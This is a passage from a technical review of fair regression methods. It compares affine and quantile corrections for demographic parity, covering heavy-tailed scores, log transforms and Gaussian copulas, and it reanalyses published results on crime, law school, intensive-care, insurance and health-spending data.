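Noise is a good reason to prefer the affine correction only in small samples. In the normal–exponential example, the affine correction leaves a KS distance of 0.16 no matter how much data there is. The quantile method of Chzhen and colleagues leaves a typical distance of about 0.08 with 500 people per group, by a large-sample approximation, and becomes the fairer of the two at roughly 120 people per group.

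If only high scores matter, an organisation can equalize just the upper part of the distribution. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require the groups' cumulative distributions to agree above a threshold $\alpha$, with the same share $p$ of each group below it. Their optimal score averages the groups' quantiles at ranks above $p$, as full parity would. At lower ranks it only caps scores at $\alpha$. If the averaged quantile at rank $p$ is below $\alpha$, the method raises it to just above $\alpha$, and the result is only approximately optimal. In the normal–exponential example, equalizing the top 5% this way adds about a third as much error as full parity does. The affine correction would leave the gap in the top 5% unchanged.

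### Heavy tails make the spread hard to estimate

The barycentre theorem assumes that scores have a finite variance in each group, and Le Nhat and colleagues keep this assumption even though they constrain only the tail. The assumption excludes some models of very large losses. If the share of scores above $x$ falls like $x^{-k}$, the variance is finite only for $k > 2$. With a heavier tail, averaging quantiles still gives every group the same distribution, but the squared error can be infinite, so it may be meaningless to call the result the most accurate fair score. The affine correction has no population version because $\sigma_a$ is infinite, and the sample standard deviation keeps growing as more data arrive.

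Even with a finite variance, the estimate of $\sigma_a$ may be poor. In a sample of $n$ people, its relative standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa-1}{4n}}, \qquad \kappa = E\!\left[\left(\frac{\eta-m_a}{\sigma_a}\right)^{4}\right].$$

| Scores | $\kappa$ | Relative error with 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 3% |
| Lognormal, log-spread 0.5 | 8.9 | 6% |
| Exponential | 9 | 6% |
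| Lognormal, log-spread 1.0 | 114 | 24% |
| $t$ distribution, 3 or 4 degrees of freedom | Infinite | Formula does not apply |

For the lognormal with log-spread 1.0, about 28,000 people are needed to match the accuracy of 500 people with normal scores. The approximation is unreliable in this case. Most samples contain too few of the very large values that determine $\sigma_a$, so they underestimate it, while an occasional sample overestimates it badly.

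Errors in $\sigma_a$ also create a larger gap between groups when scores are skewed. Suppose that two groups have identical score distributions, but the estimate of $\sigma_a$ for one is 20% too low, so the correction spreads that group's scores 25% too widely around the right mean. The KS distance between the corrected groups is then 0.05 for normal scores and 0.18 for lognormal scores with log-spread 1.0. The lognormal distance is larger because many of the scores lie close together at the bottom of the range.

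One person's score can cause an error of this size. If a group of 500 people has scores with a standard deviation of 1, and one score moves to 20, the group's standard deviation rises to 1.34 and the correction pulls the other 499 scores about 25% closer to the mean. If the correction uses ranks instead of standard deviations, the same change moves each other person's rank by at most one place in 500.

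The relevant tails are those of the scores, not the outcomes. A score is an estimate of an average, so it usually varies much less than individual claims or salaries. Very large claims still matter indirectly, because they make the least-squares weights used to compute the scores less precise.

### Solving the problem in logarithms

Analysts often model the logarithm of a skewed outcome. Predictions that satisfy demographic parity on the log scale still satisfy it on the original scale, because applying the same increasing function to everyone's score keeps equal distributions equal. A log transform can also make the affine correction exact. For example, if two groups have lognormal scores with spreads of 0.5 and 1.0 on the log scale, their log scores are normal, so the correction makes the two distributions equal, and they remain equal after exponentiating.

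Optimality does not survive. In the example with median salaries of 20,000 and 45,000, equal log-spreads and equal group sizes, the two solutions are:

- Squared error in logs: average the logarithms at each rank, which gives the geometric mean. The fair median is 30,000.
- Squared error in money: average the salaries at each rank. The fair median is 32,500.

Everyone's recommended pay is 7.7% lower under the log solution than under the money solution. The money solution leaves the average recommendation unchanged, so an employer who used the log solution would cut the expected wage bill by 7.7%, perhaps without noticing. However, the log solution raises the price of fairness, measured as squared error in money, by only 4%. In this example, multiplying all the log-based scores by $32{,}500/30{,}000$ corrects the shortfall. If the log-spreads differ, a single constant is not enough, but averaging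 the groups' quantiles in money still gives the right answer.

Feng and colleagues show that this is a general pattern. When the outcome depends on the features and the group only through the unconstrained score, and under mild conditions on the loss, the fair score at each rank is the number with the smallest average loss across groups:

$$\bar Q(u) \in \arg\min_r \sum_a p_a\,C\big(Q_a(u),\,r\big),$$

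where $C(x,r)$ is the expected loss from recommending $r$ to someone whose unconstrained score is $x$. Squared error gives the weighted mean. A Poisson model, the usual choice for counts such as the number of claims, predicts the logarithm of the expected count. Its fair score nevertheless averages the expected counts themselves and then takes the logarithm, so it behaves like the money solution.

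Under absolute error, the fair score is the median of a mixture of the groups' outcome distributions at that rank, and this median generally has no formula. With very noisy outcomes, the fair score is close to the weighted mean. With almost no noise and a 60/40 split, it is close to the larger group's own score, so nearly all of the adjustment is to the smaller group's scores.

Two common shortcuts lose even the fairness guarantee. The first is to equalize the groups' average log scores and assume that their average salaries are then equal. If two groups have the same average log score but standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0 on the log scale, the second group's average salary is 45% higher.

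Converting a predicted log salary to an expected salary can also break demographic parity. If the noise in log salary is normal, exponentiating the prediction gives the median salary for people with those features, and multiplying that by $\exp(\tau^2/2)$ gives the mean, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If $\tau$ is 0.5 in one group and 0.8 in the other, using each group's own factor creates a 22% gap between scores that satisfied demographic parity. Parity still holds after the conversion only if everyone's score goes through the same function.

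### Transforming every variable to normal scores

Logarithms are one case of a more general method. Any continuous variable becomes standard normal after the transformation $h(x) = \Phi^{-1}(F(x))$, which replaces each value with the normal quantile at its rank. If the transformed features, attribute and outcome are also jointly normal, the original data have a Gaussian copula, and all the covariance algebra applies to the transformed variables.

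The fairness guarantees carry over to the original units, because independence and conditional independence do not change when each variable goes through its own strictly increasing function. In the earlier example with skill $X$, age $A$ and salary, suppose that $Y$ is now a normal score and that the logarithm of salary is $10.8 + 0.5Y$. The best equalized-odds score was $0.585X - 0.078A$, so the recommended salary is

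$$\exp\big(10.8 + 0.5\,(0.585X - 0.078A)\big).$$

Salaries are skewed, but this recommendation is independent of age among people with the same salary. Tang and Zhang's impossibility theorem does not apply because it covers only scores that are linear in the original variables.

The recommendation minimizes squared error in the transformed outcome, log salary, but not in money. For demographic parity, the money optimum is again easy to find in this example. Xu and Strohmer prove the barycentre theorem for continuous attributes too, and applying it here multiplies the log solution by a constant, about 1.11. Equalized odds has no such shortcut. Multiplying by a constant preserves fairness, but nothing shows that the result is the best score in money.

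The method fails on three kinds of data. First, a yes/no attribute or an outcome with a spike at zero has too many tied values to become normal. A group label is a smaller problem than a spike, because the covariance rule for equalized odds requires the noise to be normal but not the attribute. Second, variables may each be normal without being jointly normal, as in Rosenthal's example with the randomly flipped sign. Third, the relationship between variables may rise and fall, and no increasing transformation can make it linear.

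A simulation by Petrulionyte and colleagues is of this last kind. They build every variable from independent normal draws, and the protected attribute is jointly normal. One feature is $\sin(2W)$, where $W$ is a normal variable that the attribute determines, minus the multiple of $W$ that makes the feature uncorrelated with $W$. The best linear score without a fairness constraint then has zero covariance with every component of the attribute, so a penalty on covariance would not change the score. Yet the score's average changes with the attribute, and these changes account for 16% of the score's variance.

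### What simulations have tested

Many regression simulations use data that meet the formulas' Gaussian assumptions. Tierny and colleagues generate 20,000 records with five features that are normally distributed within each group. They vary the groups' means, variances and correlations, and compute the outcome as an exact sum of the features and a group effect. The score distributions therefore have the same shape in every group, so the simulation confirms the formulas only under conditions where they are already proved.

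*Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (2023), which aims only for equal average predictions across groups, also draws its synthetic features and noise from normal distributions. It instead varies the outcome, using either a linear function or the sine of one, plus noise. In the Huber-loss simulation by Feng and colleagues, only the noise has heavy tails. The groups' scores differ only by a shift, so subtracting a constant would give exact parity.

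Two other designs depart from normality because of how they form the groups. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) draws three normal features for 2,000 people and forms four groups by cutting the first feature at $-0.7$, 0 and 0.7. That feature is no longer normal within a group, but the other two contribute most of the variation in the score, so the score's skewness is below 0.1 in absolute value even in the two outer groups. The experiment is only an illustration, and the paper reports a plot of the distributions but no further statistics.

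Le Nhat and colleagues split data with normally distributed features into two groups by the sign of one feature, which skews the groups in opposite directions. If the score depended on that feature alone, the affine correction would leave a KS distance of 0.15 between the two groups' scores. This distance shrinks as the other features get more weight.

The clearest tests on non-normal data come from fair classification. They are only an analogy for fair regression, because equalizing a yes/no decision requires just one suitable threshold per group. Hu, Xue and colleagues (*Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification*, 2025) classify whole curves, such as records of physical activity. They rank the cases by assuming that the curves are Gaussian processes, meaning that the values at any set of times are jointly normal. They then set each group's threshold using separate calibration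 data.

To test the assumption, Hu and colleagues replaced the normal components of the simulated curves with uniform ones of the same variance, using training samples of 1,000 to 5,000. The classifier still controlled the disparity between groups, and its accuracy was satisfactory, though it was no longer guaranteed to be optimal. It probably still controlled the disparity because the calibration step measures the actual disparity on data, so a wrong model can make the ranking less accurate without making the thresholds unfair.

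The departure from normality was also mild. Uniform variables are symmetric and have no tails. The classifier adds up many of them, and sums of independent variables tend towards a normal distribution. A normal variable has an excess kurtosis of zero, and a single uniform variable has $-1.2$. If the classifier used all 50 components, the excess kurtosis of the sum would be about $-0.1$.

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, use much harsher data to test a fair classifier with a distribution-free guarantee. They give 60 or 80 features different distributions in different subgroups, including $t$ with 3 or 4 degrees of freedom, chi-squared and Laplace. A regression version of this design would test the affine correction where the calculations above predict failure, on groups that differ in both skewness and tails. None of the regression simulations described here does this. Tang and Zhang's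 simulations with uniform and Laplace noise come closest, but they concern equalized odds.

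## Tests of the closed-form correction on crime, law school and intensive care data

Real groups' scores are unlikely to have exactly the same shape, so the affine correction will probably leave some gap between them. Tierny and colleagues applied it to three datasets, where it left KS distances of 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03. Sampling noise accounts for a good part of each figure.

### Three datasets and five predictors

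The datasets differ greatly in size and subject:

- CRIME covers 1,994 US communities. The outcome is the number of violent crimes per 100,000 people, and the groups depend on the Black share of the population.
- LAW covers law school students. The outcome is grade average and the protected attribute is race.
- GOSSIS covers more than 130,000 intensive-care patients. The outcome is the highest diastolic blood pressure in the first hour, and the protected attribute is ethnicity.

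Tierny and colleagues compared five linear predictors. Two have no fairness correction, and only one of these takes the group label as an input. The other three use the affine correction, Chzhen and Schreuder's earlier formula, and Fukuchi and Sakuma's earlier formula.

The table shows averages over 50 runs, with the KS distance as the measure of unfairness. For more than two groups, this is the largest KS distance between any pair.

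| Predictor | CRIME: KS | CRIME: RMSE | LAW: KS | LAW: RMSE | GOSSIS: KS | GOSSIS: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, with group | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 10.3 |
| Uncorrected, without group | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 10.3 |
| Chzhen and Schreuder | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 10.3 |
| Fukuchi and Sakuma | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 12.5 |
| Affine correction | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 10.4 |

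The affine correction left the smallest KS distance on every dataset. Its root mean squared error (RMSE) rose clearly only on CRIME.

The drop in distance from 0.43 to 0.07 on LAW is weak evidence about normality, because Chzhen and Schreuder's formula, which only averages the groups' intercepts and doesn't require normal scores, lowers it to 0.08. The difference between 0.08 and 0.07 is no larger than the standard deviation across runs, which is 0.01 for one method and 0.02 for the other. GOSSIS is more informative, because removing the direct effect of ethnicity hardly changes the distance there, and the improvement from 0.14 to 0.03 comes from correcting for differences in the features.

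Fukuchi and Sakuma's formula did worse on LAW than leaving race out. It measures the spread of a group's scores by the length of the slope vector, which is wrong when features are correlated or have different variances. Its poor results therefore don't show that non-normal data was the cause.

The same formula was unstable on GOSSIS, where its RMSE had a standard deviation of 3.3 across runs, compared with 0.1 for the other methods. Tierny and colleagues also report the share of variance explained within groups, averaged over groups. This share was 0.51 for the formula, with a standard deviation of 0.40, and consistently 0.69 for the other methods. Some runs must have fitted very poorly. For example, eight runs at about $-0.4$ and 42 at 0.69 would give roughly these figures. A negative value means that the slopes predict worse than no slopes at all. The paper doesn't explain the instability,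 but a likely cause is that closely related medical measurements make the separate slopes for each group hard to estimate.

### Why accuracy fell on the crime data

The theory predicts most of the loss of accuracy on CRIME. Chzhen and colleagues used the same dataset, with crime rates rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their two groups contain 970 communities with an average rate of 0.35 and 1,024 with an average of 0.13. A least-squares predictor that includes the group label reproduces these averages, so the variance of the group means is

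$$0.486 \times 0.514 \times (0.35-0.13)^2 = 0.012.$$

Equalizing the means must therefore add about 0.012 to the squared error. This raises the RMSE from 0.15 to $\sqrt{0.0225+0.012} = 0.186$, which rounds to the reported 0.19. The calculation doesn't depend on normality, but it assumes that Tierny and colleagues used the same groups and scale, which is likely because both papers follow the same earlier study in forming the groups.

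Equalizing the spreads probably explains why the variance explained within groups fell from 0.46 to 0.38. This measure ignores shifts in a group's average, so only the rescaling of slopes can change it. If the original slopes suit both groups equally well, scores that are twice as spread out in one group as in the other should produce a fall of about this size.

### How much of the remaining gap is noise

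Even a perfectly fair predictor has a positive KS distance on a finite test set. For two groups of sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$ with the same continuous score distribution, the average distance is approximately

$$0.87\,\sqrt{\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}},$$

whatever that distribution is. Two groups of 250 give about 0.08.

Tierny and colleagues used a quarter of the records for testing in their simulations, but they don't state the size of their test sets for the real data. If they also tested on a quarter of CRIME, the test set would have about 242 communities in one group and 256 in the other, and the average distance under exact parity would be 0.078. That average would be 0.09 if they tested on 20% of the data and 0.07 if they tested on 30%.

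By a rough large-sample calculation, a true KS distance of 0.07 or 0.08 would produce an average measured distance of 0.12 in test groups of this size. Subtracting 0.08 from 0.12 would give a true distance of only 0.04, but the KS distance is a maximum, so noise and real differences don't simply add up.

The table shows the same calculation for all three datasets. For LAW, the calculation uses the 20,649 students in Chzhen and colleagues' version of the data and assumes that one in six belongs to the smaller group. For GOSSIS, it assumes two groups, with one in ten patients in the smaller group.

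| Dataset | Assumed test groups | Average KS under exact parity | Reported KS | Approximate true KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIME | 242 and 256 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07–0.08 |
| LAW | 860 and 4,302 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GOSSIS | 3,250 and 29,250 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the CRIME result. A fair predictor would exceed 0.12 on only about one random split in 20, whereas 0.12 was the average over 50 splits. However, those splits reuse the same 1,994 communities, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 independent datasets would be.

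Some of the remaining true distance also comes from errors in the group means and standard deviations that the correction estimates, rather than from differences in shape. If half of the communities were used for training, errors in the estimated means alone would typically create a KS distance of about 0.02 on CRIME, compared with about 0.01 on LAW, which has a much larger training set. LAW is therefore the clearest case of misfit in shape, although CRIME has the larger reported distance.

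These distances are small compared with the 0.16 that the affine correction leaves between a normal and an exponential group. The groups' scores in these datasets seem to differ less in shape than those two distributions do. But a true distance of 0.02 on GOSSIS would still allow 1% of one group and 3% of another to score above a threshold for extra monitoring.

### Results for the full quantile correction

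Tierny and colleagues don't compare the affine correction with the full quantile correction, which needs no assumption about shape. The closest available comparison is with the results that Chzhen and colleagues published in 2020. They tested the quantile correction on five datasets, including CRIME and LAW. The other three concern grades:

- NLSY, a US survey of young people, with race as the protected attribute
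- STUD, 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools, with gender as the protected attribute
- UNIV, a confidential dataset of 5,000 university students, also with gender

They trained on 70% of the records and tested on the other 30%, repeating this 30 times. The table shows results before and after the correction for a linear model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The last column gives the average KS distance that a perfectly fair continuous score would have on a test set of that size. For LAW, STUD and UNIV, the calculation assumes groups of equal size, which minimizes the noise.

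| Dataset | Linear: KS | Linear: squared error | Forest: KS | Forest: squared error | KS under exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIME | 0.55 → 0.12 | 0.033 → 0.041 | 0.45 → 0.08 | 0.020 → 0.033 | 0.07 |
| LAW | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.107 → 0.141 | 0.11 → 0.02 | 0.046 → 0.064 | at least 0.02 |
| NLSY | 0.73 → 0.09 | 0.153 → 0.203 | 0.55 → 0.03 | 0.055 → 0.070 | size not stated |
| STUD | 0.50 → 0.04 | 4.77 → 5.62 | 0.45 → 0.02 | 3.59 → 4.18 | at least 0.12 |
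| UNIV | 0.14 → 0.02 | 2.24 → 2.98 | 0.10 → 0.01 | 1.31 → 1.49 | at least 0.04 |

The quantile correction usually left much less unfairness than competing methods but was somewhat less accurate. With the linear model on NLSY, it had a squared error of 0.203 and an unfairness (KS distance) of 0.09, compared with 0.156 and 0.50 for the most accurate competing fair method. With random forests, Chzhen and colleagues report that their method had on average about 12% more error and about 53% less unfairness than that of Agarwal and colleagues.

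Some of these KS distances are too small to be ordinary test results. Each STUD test set has only about 195 pupils, so even a perfectly fair score would have an average distance of about 0.12, but the reported values are 0.04 and 0.02. The forest method of Agarwal and colleagues has the same problem, with a reported distance of 0.07 on the same data. Many tied scores could lower the distance, but the quantile correction adds random noise to break ties. The paper gives no explanation. The comparison between methods may still be informative, but the absolute values are unreliable.

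### Affine and quantile corrections compared

On CRIME, the two corrections gave almost the same result for linear models. The affine correction had a KS distance of 0.12 and an RMSE of 0.19, and the quantile correction had 0.12 and 0.20. The quantile correction has little advantage at this sample size because, although it avoids misfit in shape, it has to estimate ranks from a few hundred communities. If Chzhen and colleagues estimated those ranks on half of the training communities, rank errors and test noise together would give an average KS distance of about 0.10, even though the method would achieve exact parity with unlimited data. They reported KS distances of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.08 for the linear, kernel and forest models.

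LAW is large enough for the quantile correction to have an advantage. The reported distance is 0.02 with the quantile correction and 0.07 with the affine correction, which agrees with the earlier calculations for large samples. But the 0.02 comes from the same table as the implausible STUD results, and with one student in six in the smaller group, test noise alone would average about 0.03, more than the reported distance.

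The studies also started from different predictors. On LAW, the uncorrected linear model of Chzhen and colleagues had a KS distance of 0.15, compared with 0.43 for Tierny and colleagues' model with race as an input and 0.13 for their model without it. On CRIME, the corresponding distances were 0.55, 0.61 and 0.55. Chzhen and colleagues' linear models thus behaved much like models without race as an input. One reason may be that they tuned their models by first selecting settings with a squared error within 10% of the best and then choosing the one with the lowest KS distance.

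The increases in error on LAW are even harder to reconcile. The quantile correction raised the squared error by 32%, while the RMSE in the affine study stayed at 0.37 after rounding, so its squared error rose by at most about 6%. If the linear model explained only 15% of the variation in grades, as it did within groups in the affine study, predicting the average grade for every student would achieve exact parity with a squared error of $0.107/0.85 = 0.126$, which is lower than the reported 0.141. In that case, estimation errors or differences in tuning, rather than parity itself, must account for part of the 32% increase.

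On CRIME, the choice of prediction model mattered more than the choice of correction. The random forest with the quantile correction had an RMSE of 0.18, slightly lower than that of either corrected linear model, and a KS distance of 0.08. An organisation that corrects a linear model because the formula is convenient may therefore give up both accuracy and fairness, although the linear model is easier to explain.

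### The claim of robustness

Tierny and colleagues conclude that their approach, though based on Gaussian assumptions, "shows strong empirical robustness on real-world data". As evidence, the preprint reports that the approach reduced unfairness by 43% on CRIME, 13% on LAW and 74% on GOSSIS, relative to the best competitor. The version published in 2026 omits these percentages but keeps the conclusion.

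Those percentages compare the affine correction with uncorrected models and with formulas that make stricter assumptions about the features. They show that the correction handles differences in means and covariances better, but they don't measure its robustness to non-normal data. A test of robustness would measure how the remaining unfairness changes as the scores become less normal. The study doesn't report the skewness or kurtosis of the scores in any group, and its simulations use only normal features.

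The datasets are also fairly mild tests. Grades and rescaled crime rates have upper and lower limits, and blood pressure rarely takes values many times its average. Linear scores tend to be more bell-shaped than the features they combine. Good results on them don't show how the correction would perform on incomes or insurance claims.

A direct test would apply the affine and quantile corrections to the same predictors and splits, and report how much the groups' scores differ in skewness and tails. It would also compare the remaining KS distances with those between randomly formed groups of the same sizes, where any difference is noise. This paired comparison would remove the differences in tuning and starting models that make the published results hard to compare.

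The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the authors'. On these three datasets, matching the groups' means and standard deviations removed most of the difference between their score distributions. The remaining KS distance was probably below 0.1, and on CRIME there is no clear evidence that the quantile correction would have done better.

### Correcting the data before training

In *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, Xu and Strohmer apply the same idea to the data instead of the scores. They transform each group's features and outcomes before training, so that an analyst can try several models without correcting each one.

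For several features, the correction needs a matrix in place of the factor $\bar\sigma/\sigma_a$. Let $C_a$ be the covariance matrix of the features in group $a$, and let $S$ be the covariance matrix that all groups will share. After centring the features, the method multiplies them by

$$T_a = C_a^{-1/2}\big(C_a^{1/2}\,S\,C_a^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}C_a^{-1/2}, \qquad S = \sum_a p_a\big(S^{1/2}\,C_a\,S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

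The second equation has $S$ on both sides, so the algorithm starts from a guess for $S$ and repeatedly substitutes the latest value into the right-hand side. With one feature, the equation gives $S = \bar\sigma^2$ and $T_a = \bar\sigma/\sigma_a$, which is the affine correction.

If features and outcomes are jointly normal within each group, the transformed features are independent of the group. Xu and Strohmer prove that the best prediction from the transformed data then satisfies parity with the smallest possible error for this type of preprocessing. Without normality, the transformation equalizes only means and covariances, but a linear model trained on the transformed features still gives every group the same average score and spread.

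A nonlinear model has no such guarantee. Suppose a transformed feature is standard normal in one group and shifted exponential in the other, as in the earlier example. A model that cubes this feature gives the groups average scores of 0 and 2, so even weak parity fails. Correcting the scores after training would at least equalize their averages. This failure is a serious drawback of preprocessing with skewed features, because one of the main advantages of preprocessing is that it can be used with any model.

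Xu and Strohmer say that the error of the affine approximation is bounded for general distributions, but their theorem concerns accuracy and doesn't bound the remaining unfairness.

For a single score and two groups, a simple bound follows from the formula for the squared Wasserstein distance given earlier. After the correction both groups have standard deviation $\bar\sigma$, so

$$W_2 = \bar\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)} \le \sqrt2\,\bar\sigma,$$

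where $\rho$ is the correlation between their matching quantiles. It can't be negative, because both quantile functions rise with rank. A bound of 1.4 standard deviations is too loose to be of much practical use.

No useful bound exists for the KS distance. Suppose 99% of one group score close to $-0.1$ and 1% score close to 9.95, and the other group's distribution is the mirror image. Both groups have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the affine correction leaves the scores unchanged, but the KS distance between them is 0.98.

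In their experiments, Xu and Strohmer found that the affine method lost almost no accuracy compared with the exact barycentre, a result they call surprising. Theory predicts this for finished scores with known distributions, because the affine correction never adds more squared error than full parity does. Accuracy is therefore not evidence that the approximation is good enough, and the remaining difference between groups has to be measured separately. Xu and Strohmer recommend the exact barycentre when strict parity is the goal and neither overfitting nor the amount of computation is a concern.

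## Income, insurance and health costs: evidence from skewed outcomes

Incomes, insurance claims and medical costs are a harder test of the Gaussian formulas than grades and crime rates, but researchers have barely tried the formulas on them. None of the studies below applies the affine correction or the covariance rule for equalized odds to such an outcome. Most use methods that need no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so their results don't show how large an error the Gaussian formulas would make.

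### Normal risk factors, non-normal claims

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give an example in which everything is jointly normal except the claim. Two risk factors $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a protected attribute $A$ each have mean 0 and variance 1. The risk factors are independent of each other, and their correlations with the attribute are $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. The claim is

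$$Y \mid X_1,X_2,A \;\sim\; N(X_1,\ 1+X_2^2).$$

$X_1$ determines the expected claim, $X_2$ determines how unpredictable it is, and the attribute has no further effect. The most accurate price is therefore $X_1$, which Lindholm and colleagues regard as free of discrimination. With $\rho_1 = 0.1$ and $\rho_2 = 0.9$, they show that this price nevertheless violates all three fairness criteria. For other correlations they offer these answers as conjectures:

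| Correlations with the attribute | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho_1>0,\ \rho_2>0$ | No | No | No |
| $\rho_1>0,\ \rho_2=0$ | No | No | Yes |
| $\rho_1=0,\ \rho_2>0$ | Yes | No | No |
| $\rho_1=0,\ \rho_2=0$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The conjectures are all correct, and short arguments prove them:

- Demographic parity: $X_1$ and $A$ are jointly normal, so they are independent exactly when $\rho_1=0$.
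- Equalized odds: the attribute equals $\rho_1X_1+\rho_2X_2$ plus independent noise. Given the price and the claim, $X_2$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average attribute is $\rho_1X_1$. This depends on the price unless $\rho_1=0$. If $\rho_1=0$ but $\rho_2>0$, a price far from the actual claim suggests a large $X_2^2$ and hence a large $A^2$, so the criterion still fails.
- Sufficiency: if $\rho_2>0$, the attribute helps to predict $X_2^2$ and therefore the variance of the claim. If $\rho_2=0$, $X_2$ is independent of the price and the attribute together, so the attribute adds nothing.

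The covariance equations do not detect much of this. The equation for sufficiency holds at all correlations, and the one for equalized odds holds whenever $\rho_1=0$. Yet with correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, two policyholders with $X_1=0$ and attributes of 0 and 2 pay the same price, although their claims have standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.1. The Gaussian results on sufficiency and equalized odds require more than normal features and a normal attribute, because both criteria also involve the outcome.

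The difference in spread can also affect what people pay. Lindholm and colleagues point out that insurers add a margin for uncertainty, and that this margin may make an otherwise acceptable price discriminatory. A margin proportional to the claim's standard deviation would be almost twice as large, on average, for policyholders like the second one.

Lindholm and colleagues also argue that demographic parity is too strict. They say that an insurer whose customers have $\rho_1=0.1$ would have to charge everyone the same price, while a competitor with $\rho_1=0$ could use $X_1$ freely. The claim about the first insurer is wrong for their own example. The price $0.988X_1-0.110X_2$ has zero covariance with the attribute and is jointly normal with it, so it satisfies demographic parity, and it explains 98.8% of the variance that $X_1$ explains. However, it gives a discount for a high $X_2$, which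 has no effect on expected claims. Their objection that the permitted price depends on each insurer's mix of customers also still holds.

### Claim counts and claim costs

In *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022) use two motor insurance datasets of 100,000 policies each. In one, 87.7% of policyholders made no third-party claim, 10.4% made one and 1.9% made two or more. They also predict the total cost of claims in euros.

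European insurers have not been allowed to use gender as a rating factor since December 2012. This rules out corrections that require knowing each person's group, such as the affine and quantile corrections. Grari and colleagues instead penalize dependence between the price and the protected attribute during training, so the insurer doesn't need the attribute to set a price.

Their main finding is that training all parts of the pricing model together gave better accuracy at every level of fairness than the traditional structure. Insurers traditionally condense information about the car and the location into two risk scores, then feed these into a final model. A fairness penalty on the final model alone can only reduce the weight on scores that are already biased, which also discards useful information. On claim costs, the traditional model's explained deviance ratio, a measure of fit, fell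 below −40 at the strongest maximal-correlation penalty, while the joint model's stayed near or above zero.

The study comes closest to testing a Gaussian conclusion when it compares penalties on ordinary correlation and on maximal correlation. Maximal correlation did best at predicting whether a policyholder claims at all, with gender as the protected attribute, except where the fairness requirement was weak. But the comparison measured fairness by the shares of men and women predicted to claim, so it provides little evidence about how a correlation penalty would handle skewed premiums.

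For equalized odds, Grari and colleagues avoid the covariance rule by applying a separate penalty to people with no claims, one claim, and two or more. This works because a count has few common values, whereas costs in euros would first have to be divided into bands. The demographic-parity penalty mostly reduced unfairness among people without claims, who make up most of the data, while the separate penalties also reduced it among those with claims. The test set is a fifth of the data, and only about 380 of its policies have two or more claims. The results appear only in plots. The fairness measure compares average predictions, so differences among the highest prices could remain.

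### Health care spending

Health insurance markets use risk adjustment formulas to predict each member's medical spending and pay insurers accordingly. *Fair regression for health care spending* (Zink and Rose, 2020) reports that current formulas underpredict spending for some groups. This gives insurers a reason to design plans that people in those groups are less likely to choose.

An established remedy requires average predicted spending in an undercompensated group to equal its average actual spending. This constraint differs from demographic parity and equalized odds. A sicker group should have higher predictions, and the constraint only prevents them from being too low on average. *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (preprint, 2019) compares five constrained or penalized methods with ordinary least squares. One new method limits a covariance involving the prediction error, and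 another penalizes the group's average undercompensation.

Constraints on averages don't require normality, because the earlier formula for least squares with one linear constraint requires only finite variances. However, a group's average prediction can be correct even when some predictions within the group are much too high and others much too low.

*Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* reports the trade-offs of such constraints in the US public insurance programme. It sets higher spending targets for minoritized racial and ethnic groups, because matching their recorded spending would have built unequal access to care into the payments. One target is an estimate of what these groups would have spent with the same access to care as non-Hispanic White beneficiaries, and the other adds 5% of mean spending.

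| Method | Payment system fit | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline regression | 12.7% | \$8,359 |
| Constrained regression, equal-access target | 12.6% | \$8,380 |
| Adjustment after fitting, equal-access target | 12.7% | \$8,367 |
| Constrained regression, 5% target | 12.7% | \$8,374 |
| Adjustment after fitting, 5% target | 12.7% | \$8,366 |

The largest increase in error is only 0.25%, partly because medical spending is very hard to predict. Suppose spending has a standard deviation of \$20,000 and predictions are right on average for a group that makes up 10% of members. Paying \$600 more for each of them would raise the squared error by only about 0.01% of the variance of spending. Total error on such a noisy outcome is therefore a poor way to tell a well-chosen correction from a badly chosen one.

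### What happens to individual predictions

*Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* compares predictions for the same 1,000 people or communities before and after applying a fairness constraint with the method of Agarwal and colleagues. One of its three datasets covers the incomes of 48,842 adults, with gender as the protected attribute. However, the model predicts the probability of earning more than \$50,000, so the outcome does not reflect the long upper tail of incomes.

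On the income data, some predictions change by almost the full range from 0 to 1. Most of the supposedly fair models were less fair than the models they replaced, so these results are not good evidence about fairness. At the strictest setting, the largest gap between a group's cumulative distribution and the population's was 0.47, compared with 0.14 for the unconstrained logistic regression. Only six of the 18 comparisons show a smaller gap. Some individual increases are reported as 1.01, which is impossible because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

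The results on the crime data are as expected. The strictest setting reduced a linear model's gap from 0.48 to 0.06. On a scale from 0 to 1, one community's predicted crime rate fell by 0.72 and another's rose by 0.12, while the average fell by 0.06. On the law school data, the same setting changed predicted grades by between −0.06 and 0.12.

Switching to a different model causes some of these changes. In one law school comparison, replacing a random forest with a linear model lowers one student's predicted grade by 0.25, even though the linear model is slightly less fair, with a gap of 0.38 instead of 0.34.

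An insurer could lose customers whose premiums rise sharply, so *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* proposes several adjustments. The simplest caps each person's increase. Another lowers all predictions by the same amount, so that nobody's increases, which leaves the gap between groups unchanged but costs the company revenue. A third shrinks all changes to fit a chosen range and then restores the original average.

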